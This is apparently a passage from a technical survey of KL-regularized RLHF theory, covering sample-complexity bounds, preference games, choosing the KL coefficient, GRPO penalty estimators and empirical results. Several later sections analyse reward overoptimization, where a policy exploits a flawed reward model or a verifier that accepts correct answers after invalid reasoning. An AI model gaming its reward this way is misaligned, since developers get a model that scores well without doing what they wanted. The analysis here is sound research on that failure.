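With n samples per pair, the largest error in the estimated Q* is of order √(H³/n). By the quadratic bound, the loss at any single state is then at most of order H³/(βn). A run lasts about H steps, so summing this bound over the steps gives a total loss of at most order H⁴/(βn).

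This sum is too large because the errors at successive states are closely related. Along one run of the learned policy, the estimated transitions cause an error at each state-action pair visited. Apart from a small correction for the KL terms, the error in Q̂ at any point in the run is the expected discounted sum of the errors from that point on. Each action and each transition changes this expectation. The changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the discounted sum over the whole run, which is of order H³/n.

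The loss at a state depends on how much the error in Q̂ varies across actions, which is the part of the variance that comes from the choice of action. Summed over the run, these parts are at most of order H³/n. Dividing by β gives a gap of order H³/(βn).

### Simulations of the horizon dependence

The earlier simulation with a horizon of 40 used this two-action problem, and the slow rate gave way to the fast rate at about n = H³/β². Liu also varied the horizon from 20 to 320 with β = 1 and n = 256H³, which is well within the fast regime. The gap multiplied by βn grew like $H^{3.02}$, close to the predicted H³ and clearly below H⁴.

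The third factor of H comes from repeated visits. A run that returns to the same pair about H times incurs the same estimation error each time. Liu tested this by unrolling each repeating state into a chain of separate states with the same transition probabilities, so that no run could visit a state twice. The calculated gap then grew like $H^{2.06}$, compared with $H^{3.07}$ for the original problem over the same range.

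This result supports the conjecture of Tiapkin and colleagues. In an episodic problem whose transitions may differ from step to step, no run visits the same pair at the same step twice, and there are K = HSA pairs to learn. Replacing H³ with H² gives a total of H³SA/(βε) transitions, or H²SA/(βε) episodes, which is the conjectured number. The result doesn't prove the conjecture, because Liu's H² bound holds only in the limit of large n and with a simulator.

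For large n, Liu also derives the gap itself. Let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s under the optimal policy. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_s d(s)\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi^*(\cdot|s)}\big(\hat Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\big),$$

averaged over datasets. This is the multi-step form of the variance integral for small errors. On seven test problems, including randomly generated MDPs and a ring of 100 states, the measured gap at n = 1,000,000 agreed with the prediction to within 2.1%. The predicted values spanned four orders of magnitude, so the agreement is strong evidence for the formula.

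The worst case can be much worse than a typical one. For a random MDP with 10 states, 4 actions, H = 20 and β = 0.5, the predicted gap is about 0.32/n, while H³/β is 16,000. The formula also indicates where to sample more. Taking more samples at noisy transitions that the optimal policy frequently visits lowered the gap by a factor of up to 2.57 compared with sampling every state-action pair equally, though a learner would first have to estimate which transitions these are.

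### Fixed datasets

Without a simulator, the known bounds are much weaker. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, analyse a method that goes through a fixed dataset once and adjusts one estimate of Q* after each observed transition. A pessimistic version needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^7SAC^*}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

transitions. Here C* compares how often the optimal policy and the data visit each state-action pair, and the data need not come from the reference policy.

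Without pessimism, the rate is still 1/ε, but the bound contains a factor of $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, about 6 × 10⁴⁷ at H = 10 and β = 1. The factor arises because the proof has to compare the learned policy with the optimal one through their density ratio at every step, and these ratios multiply across steps. Pessimism avoids this comparison by allowing all errors to be measured under the optimal policy, as for KL-PCB. Choosing β of order H² would also remove the exponential factor, but it would leave little to learn. At β = H(H + 1), applying Hoeffding's lemma at each step shows that the reference policy is already within about H/24 of the optimum.

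The table gives the fast-rate bounds in a common unit. Rewards are at most 1 per step, each episode counts as H transitions, and K = HSA. In the second row, d is the dimension for a single step.

| Bound | Source of the data | Transitions for a gap of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Tiapkin and colleagues | the learner explores | H⁹S⁴A/(βε) |
| Zhao and colleagues | the learner explores | H⁶·d·log N/(βε) |
| Hao and colleagues | fixed dataset | H⁷SAC*/(βε) |
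| Liu | simulator | H⁴SA/(βε) |

Only the last row has a matching lower bound, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from exploration or poor coverage and how much comes from loose proofs. The high powers of H can also cancel the benefit of the better rate. The best offline method for raw reward needs order H⁴SC*/ε² transitions. Ignoring differences in the objective and coverage number, the bound of Hao and colleagues is smaller only when ε is below β/(H³A), which is 0.0001 for H = 10, A = 10 and β = 1.

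### Text generation

A language model also makes a sequence of decisions, one per token. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and an action appends the next token. This transition is deterministic and known, so the learner has no dynamics to learn. In Liu's setting, where the rewards are known too, it would need no samples.

What remains unknown in RLHF is the reward. If people judge only complete responses, the problem is the bandit over whole responses from the earlier sections. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so

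$$\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_t|x,a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|x,a_{<t})},$$

where $a_{<t}$ are the tokens before position t. Averaged over responses from π, the left side is the KL divergence between whole responses and the right side is the sum of the penalties at each token. With no discounting, the two objectives are identical. They also have the same optimal policy, since choosing each token with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q^*/\beta}$ produces whole responses with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$.

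For example, suppose every response has two tokens, the reference policy chooses A or B as the first token with equal probability, and β = 0.1. After A, the reference policy's second token is equally likely to earn a reward of 1 or 0. After B, the reward is always 0.5. The values after A and B are 0.93 and 0.5, so the optimal policy starts with A 98.7% of the time. Reweighting the complete responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives the same probability.

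The number of labels therefore has no separate factor for response length, although longer responses may need a larger reward class. This matters for text, where the bounds in the table would be useless. Each sequence of tokens would count as a state, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens.

The reduction fails when the policy does not control part of the sequence, such as a user's replies in a conversation or the results of a web search. These transitions may be random, and reweighting whole conversations by $e^{r/\beta}$ would change the probabilities of the user's replies, which the policy cannot do. Liu shows that learning such a reweighted distribution can take a number of samples exponential in H/β. The regularized objective leaves the transitions unchanged, and the polynomial bounds for MDPs apply to it.

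### Preferences that no reward explains

The bandit model also assumes that some reward function explains people's preferences. Suppose three labellers rank three responses, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. If each comparison goes to a random labeller, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. No reward function can produce this cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

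Theorists then describe the problem as a game between two policies. Each player wants its response to win the comparison and pays a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The first player's payoff is

$$\Pr(\pi_1\text{ beats }\pi_2)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the second player's is the opposite, up to a constant. The goal is an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy. The game is symmetric, so both play the same policy there. In the example with a uniform reference policy, each response has probability 1/3. The suboptimality gap becomes the amount that a player could gain by switching to the best reply.

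A short argument extends the quadratic bound to games. Let π̂ be the equilibrium for estimated win probabilities with errors of at most M. If the opponent always plays π̂, each response's estimated reward is its estimated chance of beating π̂, and π̂ is the optimal regularized policy for these rewards. The true rewards differ from them by at most M, so a best reply can gain at most M²/(2β). For M = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.0005. The duality argument used earlier for bandits gives the same bound for any penalty with the same degree of strong convexity.

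*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves a quadratic bound of this kind for general strongly convex penalties and uses it for online learning. In its preference model, the chance that one response beats another depends on the features of both through a skew-symmetric matrix, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. Such a matrix can represent cyclic preferences. The fast rate also needs feature diversity, meaning roughly that the responses the learner sees vary in every direction of the feature space. Under this assumption, the regret of greedy sampling grows only polylogarithmically with the number of rounds. The assumption largely replaces an exploration bonus, because even a learner that never explores on purpose receives information about every direction.

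A second method in the same paper explores for a while, then keeps one policy. Its regret has no polynomial factor in the number of features, except through the constant that measures feature diversity.

Markov games combine the two extensions, with two players who act over several steps. Hao and colleagues describe a May 2026 method by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SE-POPO) that reaches the 1/ε rate from a fixed dataset when one player's gain is the other's loss. It estimates Q-values from the last step back to the first. It requires unilateral concentrability, which means the data must cover the equilibrium and also what happens when one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other plays any policy. Without that coverage, the learner cannot rule out a profitable deviation.

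The method uses no pessimism, and factors exponential in 1/β can accumulate over the horizon, as in the offline Q-learning bound. For single-step games, Hao and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues that uses the game's skew-symmetry to avoid the exponential factor without pessimism.

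## Can the bounds guide the choice of KL coefficient in practice?

Each KL coefficient defines a different target policy, so a faster rate at a larger coefficient does not show that the larger coefficient is better. In the earlier example of two equally common responses with rewards 1 and 0, a learner needs about a tenth as many labels at β = 1 as at β = 0.1 because its target is easier. But that target is also less useful, since the optimal policy picks the better response only 73% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1.

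Some developers want the penalty for its own sake. In their paper on logarithmic regret, Zhao and colleagues mention that preference training without regularization can lower a model's scores on mathematics benchmarks. A developer who wants to preserve such abilities can set β to the amount of reward they require for each unit of KL divergence. The law then gives the number of labels needed at that β, but it cannot determine how much reward to require. A developer who only wants raw reward can look for the β that gives the best guarantee.

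### From the regularized objective back to raw reward

Write R(π) for the raw reward of a policy, so that $R(\pi)=J(\pi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with the divergence averaged over prompts. Let $\pi^\circ$ be a policy with the highest raw reward, and let L be its KL divergence from the reference policy. For any learned policy π̂,

$$R(\pi^\circ)-R(\hat\pi)=J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)+\beta L-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

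The optimal regularized policy π* maximizes J, so $J(\pi^\circ)\le J(\pi^*)$. The last divergence is never negative. Therefore

$$R(\pi^\circ)-R(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]+\beta L.$$

The shortfall in raw reward is at most the suboptimality gap plus a bias of βL. More labels reduce the gap but not the bias.

If several responses tie for best, we can choose $\pi^\circ$ to be the reference policy restricted to them. Then L is the average over prompts of log(1/p), where p is the total probability that the reference policy gives to the best responses. If p = 0.01 for every prompt, L is about 4.6.

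The bias can come within a factor of two of the bound βL. Suppose one response has reference probability 0.01 and a reward 0.46 higher than all the others. At β = 0.1, its higher reward offsets its low reference probability, so π* picks it about half the time and falls short of the best reward by 0.23, while βL is 0.46. The bound is looser in easier problems. In the earlier example with a reward difference of 0.015, βL is 0.069, but the shortfall was 0.0069.

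To guarantee a bias of at most ε, the developer needs β ≤ ε/L. With ε = 0.01 and L = 4.6, β can be at most about 0.002. This is below ε, so the slow rate of v/ε² applies. If L is less than 1, β can be somewhat larger than ε, and the fast-rate formula v/(βε) becomes vL/ε² at the largest allowed β. The number of labels still grows as 1/ε², because halving ε also halves the largest allowed β.

In multi-step problems the bias accumulates over the run. Liu bounds it by βH log A for a uniform reference policy with A actions and an effective horizon of H steps. With H = 100, A = 10 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible total reward, β has to be at most about 0.004 to keep this bound within ε.

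### A penalty that moves with the learner

A KL penalty can help a learner maximize raw reward if the coefficient is small enough or the reference policy changes during training. In *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022) analyse an algorithm with a changing reference policy for discounted MDPs with a simulator. In each iteration, the algorithm updates its value estimates from fresh samples and computes a new policy. It penalizes KL divergence from the previous iteration's policy and adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness.

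The penalty makes each new policy depend on a weighted sum of all the value estimates so far, so their independent sampling errors partly cancel. If τ is the KL coefficient and κ the entropy coefficient, an estimate from j iterations ago has weight $\alpha^j$ with α = τ/(τ + κ). These weights depend only on the ratio of the coefficients, so both coefficients can go to zero at a fixed ratio without changing the averaging. Kozuno and colleagues analyse that limit. In one of their theorems, α equals the discount factor, which for H = 100 means that τ is 99 times κ.

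With S states and A actions, the algorithm needs on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithms. This is the best possible sample complexity for raw reward, and the proof covers ε up to 1/√H. Earlier algorithms that store value estimates but no transition probabilities needed extra variance-reduction steps to achieve it. With positive coefficients, the regularized value of a state differs from the true maximum by up to (τ + κ) log A, and the final bound multiplies this error by a constant that depends on H, so the coefficients must again shrink with ε. The penalty lets a simple algorithm match the sample complexity of the best ones, but the rate stays at 1/ε².

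### Minimizing the bounds over β

We can now look for the β that minimizes the sum of the sampling error and the bias. The calculations below use only upper bounds, so they show which β has the best guarantee, which may not be the β that performs best.

Start with a pessimistic learner and a fixed dataset. Its sampling error depends on the coverage of π*, which changes with β, but one number C works for every β. At each prompt, the density ratio of π* is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and Z is at least p times the largest value of $e^{r/\beta}$. The ratio therefore never exceeds 1/p. Let C be the largest value of 1/p over all prompts. This also gives L ≤ log C. With the size of the reward class and all constants set to one, the bound on the shortfall is

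$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},\ \frac{C}{\beta n}\Big\}+\beta L.$$

For C = 100, L = 4.6 and n = 100,000 labels, the terms are:

| β | Sampling error | Bias βL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |

The sampling error stops growing once β falls below √(C/n), about 0.03 here, while the bias keeps falling. Their sum is smallest at β = 0, so the bound does not justify a penalty for this learner. However, if L is well below 1 because the reference policy already gives the best response to most prompts, a positive β can reduce the bound by a factor of order √L.

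The result is different for a learner that optimizes its fitted reward without pessimism. The online bound of Wu and colleagues contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. Leaving out the size of the class and logarithms, the average gap over n rounds is of order $e^{1/\beta}/n$, and the bound on the shortfall becomes

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{n}+\beta L.$$

The first term is below 1 only if β exceeds 1/log n, which is 0.087 for n = 100,000. With L = 4.6, the sum is smallest at β ≈ 0.115, where it equals 0.59, a weak guarantee when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee also improves very slowly with more labels, because halving 1/log n requires squaring the number of labels. The threshold on β would double under the offline theorem, because that theorem contains $e^{2/\beta}$.

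If β is above the threshold of 1/log n, no single response with reference probability below 1/n can dominate the learned policy. Such a response will often be missing from the data, so its estimated reward may be badly wrong. The penalty lets the learned policy multiply the response's reference probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is less than n when β is above the threshold. In the earlier example of an overestimated rare response, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the learned policy's probability of picking it from 60% to 11%. But a language model has an enormous number of responses that are missing from any dataset, and their probabilities add up, so 1/log n is not a safe value in general.

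The same threshold appeared in Huang and colleagues' proof of DPO's failure for β up to 1/(2 log n). Their own method, χPO, is also hard to tune. Its best coefficient depends on how well the data cover each policy and on each policy's true reward, and they note that it is unclear how to choose it from data. A coefficient of order 1/√n requires no knowledge of coverage, but the bound on the number of comparisons then grows with the square of the coverage number. With a coverage number of 100, this bound is a hundred times larger than with the best coefficient.

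So the recommended β ranges from zero to above 0.1 for the same n, depending on whether the learner corrects for uncertainty. A developer whose method matches neither case exactly cannot get a value of β from the theorems.

### What a reported coefficient means

The β in a training report is often a different quantity from the β in the theorems, even after accounting for the reward scale. Many recent projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The formula in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) does not divide the KL penalty by this standard deviation.

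Let s be the standard deviation of the rewards at a prompt. Up to a shift, GRPO weighs r/s against β times the divergence. This is the same trade-off as weighing r against βs times the divergence, so the effective coefficient is βs. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 1% of the time. A nominal β of 0.04 then gives an effective coefficient of 0.02 in the first case and about 0.004 in the second. The effective coefficient also changes during training as the success rate changes, so GRPO does not maximize one regularized objective with a fixed coefficient.

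The position of the penalty also matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that standard RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Nobody can compute the exact divergence over all possible responses, so both methods estimate it from samples. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) lists three common estimators, k₁, k₂ and k₃. For a token sampled from the current policy π, let u be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under π.

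| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient if placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | −log u | KL(π‖π_ref) | zero |
| k₂ | (log u)²/2 | close to KL(π‖π_ref) if the policies are close | gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) |
| k₃ | u − 1 − log u | KL(π‖π_ref) | gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) |

The last column follows from differentiating each formula while holding the sampled token fixed. For k₁, the derivative is the gradient of log π, whose average under π is zero because probabilities sum to one. A k₁ penalty in the loss therefore has no effect on average, although k₁ works correctly when subtracted from the reward. For k₃, the average gradient is that of the forward KL divergence at each token. The forward-KL objective has a different optimal policy and different coverage requirements, as described earlier. These averages assume that the tokens come from the current policy, and they change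 if the optimizer reuses responses from an older one.

Estimators also differ in noise. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment with a language model tuned for sentiment, whose divergence from its original version is about 6.7. The plain estimate from a single response, which is k₁ for whole responses, had a standard deviation of 3.3. Adding Schulman's control variate with full weight, which gives k₃, raised it to 35.7. With ten responses, it was still 11.3. The control variate reduces noise when the policies are close, but here a few responses with very large values of u dominate the average. At β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 35.7 corresponds to 3.6 units of reward.

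*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that early RLHF projects used the k₁ estimator and studied the strength of the penalty, but that nobody had systematically studied how the choice of estimator affects the trained model. Two reports with the same β may therefore describe penalties that differ in strength or move the model towards different policies.

### Training with a small penalty or none

Many recent projects that train language models to reason use no KL penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo omit it, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL keep it. Both groups report strong results. The Skywork-OR1 team compared training with and without the penalty on a model with 7 billion parameters. According to the survey, the penalty pulled the model back towards the reference policy until the divergence was nearly zero, and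 the model's score on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The team then dropped the penalty.

Later work often starts from this experience. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets β = 0 and cites earlier reports of better performance without the penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) tries values from 0 to 0.001 and chooses 0, which also reduces computing overhead.

Removing the KL penalty can have little effect on accuracy. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) compares three variants of GRPO with and without the penalty. Removing it raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 53.4% to 54.0% for standard GRPO and from 52.6% to 52.8% for a variant that favours short answers, but lowered it from 54.1% to 53.3% for the paper's own method. These differences are all below one point and vary in direction, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer keeping or removing the penalty.

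In machine translation, *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) found that the KL penalty mainly affected response length. Without it, responses became longer as training continued. Translation quality improved considerably with or without the penalty in the first 400 steps, before most of the increase in length.

These results fit the raw-reward calculation with β = 0, but the number of labels has little to do with it. In mathematics, a program can check the answer, so the learner does not have to estimate a reward function and has no estimation error to exploit. That leaves only the bias, which is smallest without a penalty. The program can still check the wrong thing, for example by accepting a correct final answer after invalid reasoning, but more samples do not reduce this error.

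Removing the penalty does not always work. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models from scratch on tasks where reward is rare and comes only at the end. With β = 0, GRPO's error rose during training, and a penalty with β = 0.04 prevented this. The experiments had no separate reference model, so the penalty measured divergence from the policy that generated the current batch of responses. This kept the policy near the data while the optimizer made several passes over it. The penalty resembles the moving penalty of Kozuno and colleagues more than the fixed penalty in the bandit theorems. For a language model on grade-school math problems, the same paper uses a coefficient of 0.001.

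In *Where to Look* (2026), a model had to move through a scene until its view matched a target, and training made it worse at both KL coefficients tested. The starting model succeeded 24.8% of the time. After GRPO training on single turns, success fell to 15.0% with β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with β = 0.01. A strong penalty limits the damage from a harmful training signal because it limits how far training can move the model. A sweep over β that leaves out the starting model would show that β = 0.05 did better than β = 0.01, but not that both did worse than no training.

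### A test with human preferences

With a reward learned from people's comparisons, the classic concern is reward overoptimization, where the learned score keeps rising while the true quality falls. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues from 2022, among others, for the observation that quality declines as the model moves away from the reference policy. Their own later test compares DPO and χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a fixed set of human preferences and a model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The win rates are averages over three runs:

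| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

DPO, which has no correction for uncertainty, performs very poorly after a tenfold reduction in β. χPO, which has one, loses at most six points and gains at four passes. The two calculations predict this pattern, since the bound becomes very large at small β for a learner without pessimism but not for a pessimistic learner. However, the test does not confirm the threshold of 1/log n. Two values of β are too few to locate a threshold, and because preference labels fix the unit of reward, comparing β = 0.05 with 1/log n would require knowing the range of the rewards.

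The number of passes affects the result as much as some changes in β. At β = 0.05, going from one pass to four lowers DPO's win rate by 18 points. The theorems assume exact optimization, so the number of passes does not appear in them. In practice, stopping early keeps the model near its starting point and acts as a second form of regularization, so the best β for one pass may be too small for four.

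### Where training departs from the theorems

The bounds cannot predict the best coefficient, partly because they assume exact optimization. With β = 0, a planning oracle would return a greedy policy, which performs well if the reward estimates are accurate. An actual optimizer may instead collapse, as GRPO did on the sparse-reward tasks. A developer may choose β = 0.04 to prevent such a collapse, but the theorems do not cover this use of the coefficient.

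Realizability is a stronger idealization, because it means that every error comes from having finitely many labels. Suppose instead that the best function in the class is still wrong by up to b on some responses. The quadratic bound does not depend on where an error comes from, so it still limits the gap to b²/(2β), but more labels no longer reduce it. The bound on the raw-reward shortfall becomes

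$$\min\Big\{2b,\ \frac{b^2}{2\beta}\Big\}+\beta L.$$

For b = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound is smallest at β ≈ 0.07, where it equals 0.14, compared with 0.2 at β = 0. So an imperfect reward model can justify a positive coefficient even with unlimited data, and the best value depends on b instead of n. If L is above 2, the bound is again smallest at β = 0.

A reward model may also make its worst errors on responses that the reference policy almost never produces. Suppose ordinary responses have reward 0.5, and the reward model gives a score of 1 to a group of worthless responses that the reference policy produces once in a million responses. A dataset of 100,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of them. At β = 0.05, the learned policy produces them 2% of the time and has a raw reward of 0.49. At β = 0.03, it produces them 95% of the time, and its raw reward is 0.03.

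The change happens near β = 0.5/log(1,000,000) ≈ 0.036, where the extra score of 0.5 offsets the rarity of these responses. A sweep over β with fresh human judgements can find such a threshold, but the bounds cannot, because the threshold depends on how rare the bad responses are and how much the reward model overrates them.

Coverage, C, is unknown for the same reason. To compute it for a language model, a developer would need to know the best responses to every prompt and how likely the reference policy is to produce them. Without C, the developer can't calculate √(C/n), and for a fixed n, a hundredfold change in C changes the result tenfold.

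The human labels also introduce errors. If raters consistently prefer longer answers to equally good short ones, collecting more of their comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. The suboptimality gap may then shrink at the fast rate while the model gets no better at what the developer wanted. The prompts can also change after training, but the theorems assume their distribution stays the same.

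### Does logarithmic regret explain the efficiency of RLHF?

Zhao and colleagues suggest in their introduction that their theory explains why large language models can improve with relatively little additional training. They point out that a 52-billion-parameter Claude model and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, and that developers trained leading open-source chatbots by direct preference methods with fewer than 100,000 samples. They note that traditional deep reinforcement learning needs far more data, and that nobody had established a theoretical connection between KL regularization and efficient learning. They intend their logarithmic regret bound to provide that connection.

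The examples do not test that explanation. A rate describes how the gap changes as the number of samples grows, and a single successful run gives only one point on that curve. A model that performs well after 100,000 samples could have followed 1/√n or 1/n. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the regularized gap at several sample sizes. The slope measurements described so far come from small bandits and MDPs in which the optimal regularized policy was known exactly.

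The comparison with deep reinforcement learning also involves differences other than the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues cite the 2016 work on AlphaGo as an example of the traditional approach. A Go program and a chatbot differ in their tasks, their horizons and their training before reinforcement learning starts. A pretrained language model already produces good answers to many prompts, so even without a KL penalty it may need few labels to learn to produce them more often.

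The reasoning projects that set β = 0 are a better comparison, since they keep the pretrained model and remove the penalty. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, standard GRPO did about equally well with and without the penalty. If the penalty were the main source of efficiency, removing it should have made a clear difference. This result is consistent with the regret theorem, because accuracy is a form of raw reward and the theorem concerns the regularized objective. But it counts against using the theorem to explain improvements in accuracy.

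Finally, the upper bound is far too large to explain why training succeeds with under 100,000 samples. Suppose the reward is linear in 4,096 features, a typical width for a model with 8 billion parameters. The eluder dimension and log N are then each at least of order 4,096, so their product is about 17 million. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula $d_{\mathcal R}\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ gives about 17 billion samples with all constants set to one. Even if a better proof removed one factor of 4,096, the bound would still be about 4 million. Training may need far fewer samples because the useful part of the reward depends on far fewer features, or because the model only has to learn which of its existing behaviours people prefer. To explain this, a bound would have to account for the structure of the pretrained model, which enters the present bounds only through the reference policy and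 its coverage.
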